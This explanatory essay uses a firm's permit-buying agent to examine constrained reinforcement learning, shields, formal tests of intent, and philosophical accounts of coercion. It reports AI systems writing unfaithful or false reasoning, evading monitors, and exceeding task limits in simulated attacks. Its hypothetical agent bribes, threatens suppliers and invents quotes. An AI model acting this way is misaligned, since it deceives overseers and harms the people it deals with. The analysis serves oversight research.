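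CPO did much better than that in practice. On simulated robot tasks, it kept the cost close to the limit, while a method with a gradually adjusted multiplier often over- or under-corrected. Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties for each unit of cost. When a four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a circle, a penalty of 1 led to massive violations, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

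### How well current methods keep to the budget

Recent tests mostly use simulated robots, where the simulator measures the cost exactly. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe-learning algorithms on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with a cost budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a common training algorithm with an adjusted multiplier, finished within the budget in 23 of the 24 settings, while the other six algorithms did so in 25% to 83%. But PPO-Lagrangian was also cautious, and earned the highest reward of any compliant method in only two settings.

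In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results. They tested two ways of adjusting the multiplier on eight tasks with two budgets each. In 11 of the 32 results, the average cost near the end of training was over budget. Most of the overruns were small, but in one case the cost was 27.5 against a budget of 10. Individual runs also varied widely, so Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter budget than the one they need.

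Agents exceed their budgets more often during training. In two simulated driving and pushing tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit for 68% and 81% of training. Their own method, which estimates disturbances and corrects for them before they build up, reduced this to 42% and 47%. Tomilin and colleagues tracked the training of some constrained methods on a CRAX task in which a humanoid robot has a speed limit. All but one exceeded the budget at some point, but all complied at the end.

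### Setting the budget to zero

A firm that wants no bribes could set d to 0. *SB-TRPO (2025)* argues for this whenever something must never happen. If costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero, whereas any positive budget allows an arbitrary "acceptable risk". With d at 0, the best policy in the permit example would never bribe and would earn 10.

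A budget of zero works only if some policy incurs no cost. If the firm has to make payments, and one honest payment in a thousand ends up with an official whatever the agent does, then no policy can meet that budget when the cost function counts such payments. *Feasible Actor-Critic (2021)* shows that in states where no policy can comply, the update drives the multiplier to infinity. Even when a policy can comply, J_C − d is never negative if d is 0, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. A single payment for a soil survey, mislabelled as a bribe, would therefore raise the multiplier for the rest of training.

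A zero budget also removes the slack that the theory relies on. The *Slater constant* ζ is the furthest that any policy can stay below the budget. Honest dealing costs nothing, so for the firm ζ equals d. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best reward. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows as

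SAH³/ε² if the cost may exceed the budget by ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. Cutting the firm's budget from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the stricter figure by 100. At zero the formula gives no finite answer. A better algorithm may not help: *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP (2022)* constructs a problem without slack in which no method can ensure zero violations from samples.

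The agent usually learns what is forbidden by doing it and incurring the cost. *TraCeS (2025)* acknowledges that Lagrangian methods, including its own, aim at eventual compliance and can behave unsafely early on. That is harmless in a simulator, but a firm that trained its agent on live permit applications would be paying real bribes. The agent also has fewer violations to learn from as it improves. If it bribes once in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no bribe, in which case the measured cost is zero.

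The same arithmetic limits what the firm can conclude from a clean record. An agent that bribes in 1% of episodes has a 5% chance of getting through 300 episodes without a bribe. With 95% confidence, 10,000 clean episodes rule out only bribery rates above about three in 10,000. If the firm can recognise a bribe before the money goes out, it would do better to mask the action or use a shield.

### Limiting the probability or the tail

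Other constraints replace the expected cost with something stricter. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that this probability is never more than the expected number of violations. In the permit example, each episode has at most one bribe, so the two are equal, and a chance constraint of 1% still allows 100 bribes in 10,000 permits.

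Expected cost and the probability of any violation differ when one episode can contain several violations. If ten bribes occur in one episode out of every thousand, the expected cost is 0.01 per episode, but the chance of any bribe in an episode is only 0.1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on this probability, though the two constraints are not equivalent.

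Counting violations can also hide how bad they are. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compares methods on a simulated four-legged robot. One method exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 each time, and another in 36%, by about 6 each time, so their average excess across all episodes was about the same.

A constraint on the *conditional value at risk* deals with severity by limiting the average cost in the worst episodes, say the worst 5%. *TRC (2023)* adapts a CPO-style update to this constraint. If the firm's agent bribes in 1% of episodes, those episodes make up a fifth of the worst 5%, and the average cost in that 5% is 0.2. To lower that average to 0.01, the agent must bribe in no more than 5 of every 10,000 episodes. A limit on the 95th percentile of cost would be much weaker, since that percentile is zero for any bribery rate below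 5%.

The strictest version requires the total cost to stay within d in every episode, with probability 1. A bribe has a cost of 1, so any budget below 1 then rules out bribery. One approach adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can take it into account. PPO-Sauté, the algorithm of this type in CRAX, kept even its average cost within the budget in only six of the 24 settings.

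### The cost function and the shield

In all these versions, someone must supply the costs. Wachi and colleagues treat the cost function, or the set of unsafe states, as given. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues divided states into safe and unsafe and assigned a cost of 1 to each unsafe state. A cost of 1 for a bribe and 0 for anything else is a predicate written as a number, and it needs the same information as a shield's labels.

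Costs can be fractions, so the firm could assign 0.25 to each of the four $5,000 payments because one of the four is clearly a bribe. The soil survey and the permit payment would still have the same cost, and training would favour whichever earned more. A program can learn costs from examples, as in TraCeS, but a person or an automated monitor still has to label the examples.

| | Shield that allows no risk | Constrained MDP |
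|---|---|---|
| When it acts | At run time, before each action | In training; nothing checks the finished policy's actions |
| What it promises | No forbidden state at any step, if the labels and the model are right | An expected cost of at most d, if training finds such a policy |
| Effect of labelling a bribe as permitted | The bribe goes through whenever the agent proposes it | The bribe costs nothing, so training encourages it |
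| Effect of labelling an honest payment as a bribe | The shield blocks the payment | The payment uses up the budget, so training discourages it |

Suppose the labels miss every bribe paid through a relative. In the constrained MDP, such a bribe has a reward of 30 and a cost of 0, so the best policy pays one in every episode. Over 10,000 permits, the firm pays 10,000 bribes and measures a total cost of zero. An agent trained behind a shield with the same gap could also learn to pay these bribes. But once the firm corrects the labels, the shield blocks the next one, whereas the constrained policy keeps paying them until the firm retrains it.

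Mislabelling honest deals as bribes can also do more damage in a constrained MDP than with a shield. If the labels wrongly mark 2% of honest deals as bribes, honest dealing has an expected cost of 0.02, which is twice the firm's budget, so no policy that obtains permits can comply. A shield with the same labels would block those 2% of deals and allow the rest.

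## Intent

The labels that a shield or cost function needs could refer to intent. For example, the building firm might forbid any payment intended to influence an official. This rule would distinguish the permit payment from the one for the soil survey, even though their log entries are identical, as long as somebody can find out what each payment was for.

### Whose intent counts

When the agent pays $5,000 for the permit, at least three intentions could matter. The agent may pay because it expects the permit in return. The firm's manager may have wanted bribes, or may just have set a deadline. The consultant may plan to share the money with his brother, the permit officer. If the consultant invoices for site works and arranges the permit privately, he intends a bribe, but the agent and the manager don't.

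Software can't legally commit a crime, so the law considers whether the people behind it are guilty. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains that an owner who intends an algorithm to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool. The owner's guilt is less clear if the agent learned to bribe by itself. Accomplices are normally guilty only if the person they helped committed a crime, and software can't commit one, so nobody may be criminally responsible, though a court might still find the owner negligent.

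A contract dispute in Singapore, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), raised a similar problem. A program had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the court had to decide whether the company running it had knowingly exploited a mistake. Because the program was deterministic, the judges considered what its programmer knew when writing it. That approach may not suit a program that learns its behaviour.

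The consultant's intent is the hardest for an enforcement mechanism to assess. His messages and invoices may not reveal what he agreed with his brother over dinner. The agent's instructions, budget and reward function show what the manager asked for, but not whether the manager hoped the agent would cut corners. The agent's intent is the easiest of the three to assess, because the firm can examine the agent's program, log the text it writes, and rerun it in altered circumstances.

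### Direct intent, oblique intent, recklessness and negligence

English and American criminal law grade wrongdoing partly by the state of mind behind it. Ashton arranges the grades in a hierarchy, which we can apply to an agent whose payment leads the officer to approve the permit:

- The agent has *direct intent* if it pays in order to sway the officer. The result needn't be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.
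- It has *oblique intent* if it pays for another reason but knows that the payment is virtually certain to sway the officer. The standard example is someone who blows up a plane for the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die.
- It is *reckless* if it knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the payment will sway the officer, and pays anyway.
- It is *negligent* if it doesn't see the risk but should have, perhaps because the consultant and the officer share a surname.

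The firm must decide how many of these grades its ban covers. Omitting oblique intent would leave a large gap, since Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as a goal. In some cases, English courts have accepted oblique intent as enough even for murder. Including recklessness and negligence introduces an outside standard of reasonable behaviour, and nobody has settled whether to base it on a reasonable person or a reasonable algorithm.

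An agent can directly intend a result even if it wants that result only as a means to a further goal. In *Smith* (1960), a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption, and the court held that he still intended to corrupt a public official. Ashton draws the general rule that anyone who directly intends a result also directly intends the steps needed to bring it about. The firm's agent may care only about finishing the building on time, but if it plans to get the permit by swaying the officer, it intends to sway him.

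### A causal test

These legal grades are written for juries, and implementing them in a program requires something closer to a formula. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides one for direct intent, which tests whether the agent would still have had reason to act if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

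The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*. This is a diagram of the agent's decision, the events it may affect and the agent's utility, with a function for each event that gives its value from its causes, and probabilities for background circumstances. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂ instead. It intends to cause an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set Y for which

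E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller part of Y would satisfy the inequality. U is the agent's total utility. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y regardless. In the full definition, Y is fixed only in particular background circumstances, so that the agent doesn't intend results that would have come about by luck.

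In the three cases below, the building firm's agent chooses whether to pay the consultant $5,000, and paying brings an early permit. In the first case, the agent gets only the permit, which it values at $20,000. In the second, it also gets a soil survey worth $8,000, but the permit is worth only $1,000 because the firm isn't ready to build. In the third, it gets the $8,000 survey and the permit is worth $20,000.

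| | Pay | Don't pay, permit guaranteed | Don't pay, survey guaranteed | Don't pay, both guaranteed | The agent intends to get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only | $15,000 | $20,000 | – | – | the permit |
| Survey, minor benefit from permit | $4,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | the survey |
| Survey, large benefit from permit | $23,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 | both |

In the first case, the agent would do better not to pay if the permit were guaranteed, so the permit is the reason for the payment. In the second, the agent would still pay if the permit were guaranteed but would not pay if the survey were guaranteed, so the permit is a side effect.

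In the third case, neither guarantee alone would stop the agent from paying, but the two together would. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality therefore contains both, and the agent intends both. If the survey is worth $8,000, the early permit becomes a reason for paying rather than a side effect once its value exceeds $5,000, because the agent would then pay for the permit alone. The invoice and the survey report would look the same whether the permit was worth more or less than $5,000.

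The test also gives the right answer when the outcome is unlikely. If paying the officer produced the permit only 30% of the time, paying in the first case would be worth $1,000 on average. Not paying would be worth $6,000 on average if the permit arrived on the same occasions, so the agent still intends to get the permit.

The definition by Ward and colleagues doesn't cover oblique intent. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds it with a probability threshold C. A side effect X counts if

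P(X | action) > C or P(X | action and intended result) > C.

The second condition covers unreliable methods. If the bomb on the plane has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the bomber's plan works. In the second permit case, suppose C is 0.95 and the agent puts the chance of an early permit at 97% if it buys the survey. It then obliquely intends the early permit, even though it would have bought the survey without one. If it puts the chance at 60%, it doesn't obliquely intend the early permit, though it may be reckless. Neither condition depends on the agent's utilities, so oblique intent is easier to establish in practice.

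### How the choice of model affects the answer

Ward and colleagues build on an earlier definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That definition uses much the same inequality to find which variables an agent intends to affect, then takes the intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be outside the agent's control. For example, suppose a video recommender earns reward while a user watches, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" while asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the viewing it actually causes.

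Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what a person intends depends on how someone models the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person intends the collision but not the death. If it has one variable for both, the person intends the death.

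A modeller has the same choice with bribery. If the model shows the payment causing the officer to breach his duty, and the breach leading to the permit, then the agent intends the breach as a means. If the model instead treats the breach as a description of the approval, with no effects of its own, then the agent intends the approval but not the breach, since an honest approval would have served it equally well. *Smith* suggests that a court would prefer the first model, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

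The agent's intent also depends on which alternatives the modeller compares its action with. If the alternative to paying a bribe is never applying for a permit, the agent intends to get a permit. If the alternative is an honest application that would succeed two months later, the agent intends only to get the permit sooner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the morally expected action among the alternatives, so somebody has to decide what that action is.

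### Beliefs, utilities and a causal model

In the permit example, the agent's beliefs, utilities and view of what causes what were given. A real agent may not have them in any form the firm can read.

Many reinforcement learning agents are *model-free*, meaning they learn which actions earn reward in which states without learning to predict what those actions do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) argues that such an agent can still have intentions, much as people act intentionally out of habit. Its reward function stands in for desires, and training has made it more likely to choose actions that bring about rewarded results. But it can't explain its actions or foresee their consequences, and it is hard even to communicate an instruction such as "do not lie" to it. The paper concludes that we may be able to call the agent intentional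 only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it.

For the building firm, this means keeping the simulator, which can supply the causal model the agent lacks if the simulator represents permit officers and their relatives. Ashton and Franklin compare a shield, which has its own model of the environment, to a slower, more deliberate part of the agent's mind. But the budget shield's model leaves out everything that would show why the agent paid.

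When an agent's beliefs and utilities are unknown, Ward and colleagues test for intent by changing the environment and observing how the agent responds. If it behaves differently once an outcome is guaranteed, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. They prove that this *behavioural* test agrees with the original one if the agent always finds the best policy after any change and departs from an alternative policy only for a strict gain.

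Real agents fall short of that. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent kept going right, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin, although its designers had rewarded it for doing so. The firm's agent could similarly get into the habit of paying the consultant because permits had followed such payments in training. If it kept paying after the permit was guaranteed, then by this test it would not be paying with the intention of getting the permit, even though it had learned to pay because of permits.

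A single experiment may also be inconclusive. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scores an agent's behaviour for agency and for an "intention quotient". If the agency score is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method generates a set number of similar scenarios and averages the scores, though the evidence is sometimes still insufficient.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because the experimenter only has to add a sentence to the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to chew some aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention.

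But a sentence added to guarantee an outcome can have other effects. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It is at least as likely that the added sentence, which named the explosive, alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. Similarly, if the firm's agent stops paying the consultant when told that the permit officer has already approved the permit, it may have been paying to get the permit, or the sentence may have drawn its attention to the officer.

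### Is an AI's intent easier to inspect than a person's?

An English trial judge once told a jury that they couldn't "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton replies that algorithms "can be peered into". If an agent calculates how likely a payment is to sway the officer, an investigator can look up that estimate. An investigator can also rerun the decision thousands of times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human buyer.

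Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, into readable text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI auditors with the tool were better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But the translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network, as Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. He recommends checking them independently before treating them as audit findings.

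The most convenient evidence is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write before they act. The purchasing agent might write that the consultant is the officer's brother, that paying him will speed up the approval, and that the deadline matters most, which may seem to be everything the causal test needs. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a condition for trusting such text: the prompt must influence the answer only through the written steps.

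Models often fail this condition. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications.

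Requiring an explanation to mention the hint may be too strict a test of faithfulness. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

The failures also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes argued for "yes" both times. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on.

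Decisions about money are a closer parallel to the permit payment. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university places, changing one detail of an application at a time. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debts insurmountable in one and said good credit outweighed them in the other. The models did often cite the factors that swayed them, so written reasoning has some value. But an agent that paid the officer's brother could similarly justify the payment by citing the quality of his surveys.

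*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, and that otherwise models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the text's causal role to the difficulty of the task. An agent working out a scheme with several intermediaries would probably have to write some of it down, but deciding to pay one invoice takes so little thought that the agent may not need to.

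More capable models may also need less written reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that they increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers don't regard this as proof of deception, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

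Even a full transcript can mislead its reader. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or disclosed how many records the comparison covered. It also notes that in other researchers' tests, the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed.

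Incriminating reasoning is better evidence of intent than innocent reasoning. In the institute's simulated cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in writing and then exceeded them, which is good evidence that it knew it was exceeding them. If the purchasing agent writes that the officer will approve once his brother has the money, the firm has strong evidence of at least oblique intent. If the agent gives only soil-related reasons for the survey, the firm should rerun the decision with the permit already granted and see whether the agent still chooses the survey.

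## Coercion

A threat has to reach its target to work, so if the building firm's agent threatens a supplier, the record will normally contain the message. This makes coercion easier to look for than intent. But the same words can be a threat in one situation and an offer in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or a company selling a life-saving drug.

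Most modern accounts start from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In simplified form, P coerces Q into not doing A if P tells Q that P will make doing A worse for Q than not doing it, P says this to stop Q, Q believes it, and Q holds back partly to avoid the consequence.

P's reasons also separate threats from warnings. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, describes a teacher who tells a lazy student that the student will fail. This is plausibly a warning, because the teacher would fail him anyway and didn't decide to fail him to make laziness less attractive. Similarly, if the firm reviews every supplier and always marks down the expensive ones, its agent can say so without threatening anyone.

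On Nozick's definition, a threat is coercion only if Q gives in. Kiener reports in *Coercion* that most theorists agree, although some who focus on the coercer's behaviour also count failed attempts. A check on the agent's messages before they are sent can't depend on whether the supplier gives in, so the firm's rule should cover the threat itself.

To distinguish threats from offers, most accounts compare the target's situation with a *baseline*, the situation it would or should have been in otherwise. Let V(refuse) be the value to the target of refusing the demand and taking the consequences, and V(comply) the value of giving in. The proposal is a threat if

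V(refuse) < V(baseline),

and an offer if refusing leaves the target no worse off than the baseline. Either way, the target has a reason to comply if V(comply) > V(refuse). Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home. Someone who turns down a package holiday just doesn't get the holiday.

### Three baselines

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and he saw that the two can differ. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to spare him tomorrow if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with a usual day, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

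In a milder case, suppose the consultant has wrecked one of the firm's machines every month for a year and now says he will skip a month for $5,000. A program that estimated the baseline from past months would predict another wrecked machine, so it would classify his demand as an offer.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) develops the moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the target worse off than it ought to be, which often means the proposer would violate the target's rights. For the threat to coerce, the target must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) adapts two cases from Wertheimer to show why rights seem to matter. A private pharmacist charges $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense it free, demands $50 for it. Both customers pay and get their medicine, but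 only the second could justifiably ask for the money back.

Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off, but he is only making a poorer offer. According to a companion handout, *Coercion* (2026), Frankfurt instead asked what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the merchant, the customers couldn't have bought his goods at any price, so a higher price is still an offer.

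Frankfurt made an exception for people in the proposer's power. If Q can't readily get something essential elsewhere, and P demands something unfair or improper in return for it, then P's refusal to supply it counts as a threat. His example is a drug supplier who tells an addict dependent on him to beat someone up in return for the next dose. Someone still has to decide which demands are unfair or improper, so this approach doesn't avoid moral judgment either.

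### A truthful bad review

Suppose the firm's agent tells a supplier, "Cut your price or I post a truthful bad review." In thousands of dollars, cutting the price would cost the supplier 10 and the review would cost it 50. So V(comply) is −10 and V(refuse) is −50, and the supplier has a good reason to comply. Whether the agent has threatened it depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Situation | V(baseline) | The proposal is |
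|---|---|---|---|
| Normal course of events | No review was coming | 0 | a threat |
| Normal course of events | The agent already planned to post it | −50 | an offer to hold back |
| What morality requires | The agent wasn't entitled to post it | 0 | a threat |
| What morality requires | The agent was entitled to post it | −50 | an offer to hold back |
| No agent | Either | 0 | a threat |

The last row assumes we remove the agent altogether. If we remove only its message to the supplier, a planned review still appears and the baseline is −50. Anyone who programs this test has to choose whether to remove the agent or only the message.

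Even if the review is true, the agent may not be allowed to post it, for example because the firm signed a confidentiality clause. But if the review reveals that the supplier's scaffolding is unsafe, the firm may have a duty to post it, and offering to withhold it would wrong other buyers.

Even if the agent is entitled to post the review, many people would object to its using the review to get a discount. Blackmail has the same structure, since the blackmailer threatens to do something they have a right to do. Mitchell Berman argued that a threat is wrong if carrying it out would be wrong, and by that test the agent's threat would be acceptable. Stephen White, whose *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) asks what separates permissible threats from objectionable ones, thinks that a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act isn't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains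 his view, the threatener makes the target responsible for preventing the outcome, and this may be a burden the target shouldn't have to bear. Here, the supplier would have to give a discount to avoid a review that has nothing to do with its prices.

### What a program would need to know

To establish the normal course of events, a program would need to determine whether the agent would have posted the review if it had never asked for a discount. The record may contain evidence, such as a draft written before the negotiation began or a company policy of reviewing every order. The firm could also rerun the agent without the instruction to save money.

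Usually this will yield only a probability. If the agent would have posted the review anyway with probability q, the baseline is −50q, or −30 when q = 0.6. Refusing then leaves the supplier worse off than the baseline, at −50, and complying leaves it better off, at −10. Philosophers call such proposals "throffers", and the test above counts them as threats. It counts this one as a threat for any q below 1, so a program that estimates q at 0.99 would still flag it unless someone set a tolerance.

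An agent could also move the baseline by scheduling a bad review of every supplier and then offering to cancel each one for a discount. Every one of its demands would then count as an offer. The firm could measure the baseline from before the agent scheduled anything, but a fixed starting point causes other problems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses these problems for recommender systems. If we treat any change from a person's initial state as harm, we will count changes that would have happened anyway, and beneficial ones such as learning from the news. Some researchers therefore try to estimate how people would have changed without the recommender.

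The moral baseline requires a judgment about what the supplier is entitled to, which a contract can sometimes settle. If the supplier has delivered its cement and the agent withholds the agreed payment to get a discount, a program can compare the demand with the signed price and due date. But there is no such document to settle whether a buyer may use an honest review as leverage.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) models people's freedoms and basic entitlements mathematically, partly to distinguish coercion from deception, exploitation and other wrongs. London and Heidari say they don't intend the model for automated compliance checks, which they expect would face significant ethical and technical challenges. A language model that scored the agent's messages for extortion would still need information about what was planned and what the firm was entitled to do.

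### Looking at the coercer's power

Some philosophers analyse coercion without a baseline. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, objects that Nozick's conditions explain too little about how coercers get their way. A child with a water pistol can make a demand, attach a threat to it and expect the threat to work, but can't coerce anyone. On Anderson's account, a coercer uses the power to do serious harm, or a convincing imitation of that power, to constrain what another person will do. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, argues that coercion is objectionable because it creates relationships in which one party has more power over the other.

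Some of this would be easier for a program to measure. A bad review from one customer among thousands gives the agent little power, whereas a buyer that accounts for 80% of a supplier's sales could ruin that supplier. Sales figures may be available. But Anderson's central cases involve force and violence. He says economic power and social status can also support coercion but doesn't work out how much of either is enough.

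He also deliberately leaves out of his account whether the coercer is in the right. A policeman who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him, even if the threat is justified. Similarly, the firm's agent might coerce a late contractor by threatening to have a court enforce a large penalty clause. A ban based on power alone would therefore need a list of permitted uses, and writing that list would require deciding when coercion is justified.

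Grant Lamond's account focuses on the coercer's aim, which is to threaten something *because* the target doesn't want it. That suggests a version of the causal test for intent. If the agent would have no reason to post the review once the supplier stopped caring about it, it is using the review as pressure. Anderson objects that Lamond's conditions also cover trivial threats, which may be no worse than rude.

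### Offers to someone with no alternative

Suppose a supplier will go bankrupt this week, at a cost of 100, unless it gets an order. The agent proposes one at a price so low that the supplier will still lose 90. Refusing leaves the supplier at −100, where it would have been anyway, so the proposal counts as an offer under the formula.

David Zimmerman argued that such an offer can be coercive if the proposer actively keeps the other party from something better. His example is an employer who offers a starving islander work for a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. The agent would be in a similar position if it enforced an exclusivity clause that stopped the supplier from selling to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion then lies in blocking the alternatives, and that the offer itself may be merely exploitative. Separating the two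 is useful for a purchasing rule because a program can look for exclusivity clauses.

Joel Feinberg went further and held that an offer can coerce even if the proposer had no part in creating the other person's predicament. Garnett tries to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing coercion as a wrong from coercion as something bad for the person coerced. In the second sense, a person is coerced if someone else, for purposes the person doesn't share, gets them to do something by making it their only way to avoid something terrible. A man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000 is coerced in this sense, though the buyer may have violated none of his rights. He would be just as coerced if he sold it for $1 million, though it would be harder to call him exploited.

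The desperate supplier is probably coerced in Garnett's second sense too, unless it gets another acceptable offer. But if the firm forbade its agent to make any offer that is coercive in this sense, the agent would have to avoid suppliers who badly needed the work, and this supplier would go bankrupt. It seems better to forbid threats that violate rights and to have a separate rule for offers to desperate suppliers, perhaps a minimum price.

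### Hard bargaining and manipulation

An agent that tells a supplier "cut your price or we'll buy elsewhere" is normally bargaining. But if the firm has bought from the supplier every month for years, the normal course of events includes next month's order, and losing it makes the supplier worse off. A program that uses the normal course of events as its baseline would flag one of the most common purchasing tactics as coercion. The moral baseline gives a more plausible result, because a supplier usually has no right to the next order. Frankfurt's baseline does too, because without the firm there would be no order to lose.

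On a more radical view, associated with Hale, property itself is coercive because the state enforces the owner's right to exclude others. *Are Markets Coercive?* objects that, by the same logic, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. If withholding what is one's own always counted as coercion, an agent prohibited from coercion could almost never turn down a quote on the firm's behalf.

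Manipulation differs from coercion because it usually depends on the target not noticing it. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and cite earlier work that uses it to separate manipulation from coercion and persuasion. If the agent invents a cheaper quote from a rival, it deceives the supplier without threatening it. If the agent threatens to post a review on a site where it has no account, it both deceives and threatens the supplier, which may give in as it would to a real threat.

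A filter for threatening language would miss the invented quote, which looks like any other quote. To catch it, the firm would need to check the agent's claims against the quotes it had received. Threats can also be veiled, but the supplier has to be able to understand them, so a reader with the same context might understand them too.

### When someone threatens the agent

The firm's fourth $5,000 payment went to the consultant after he threatened to wreck its machinery. This counts as a threat under all three baselines, provided he hasn't made a habit of it. The machinery would normally be safe, he has no right to damage it, and it would be in no danger without him. If his message is in the record, a program could probably recognise the threat. Whether the agent may pay is a harder question.

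Kiener warns that what counts as coercion for one purpose may not count for another. A threat to break someone's window is a wrongful interference, but it doesn't excuse killing a person, and it may not be serious enough to invalidate a contract. So the firm might let its agent pay $5,000 to protect a crane, but not falsify a safety certificate to protect it.

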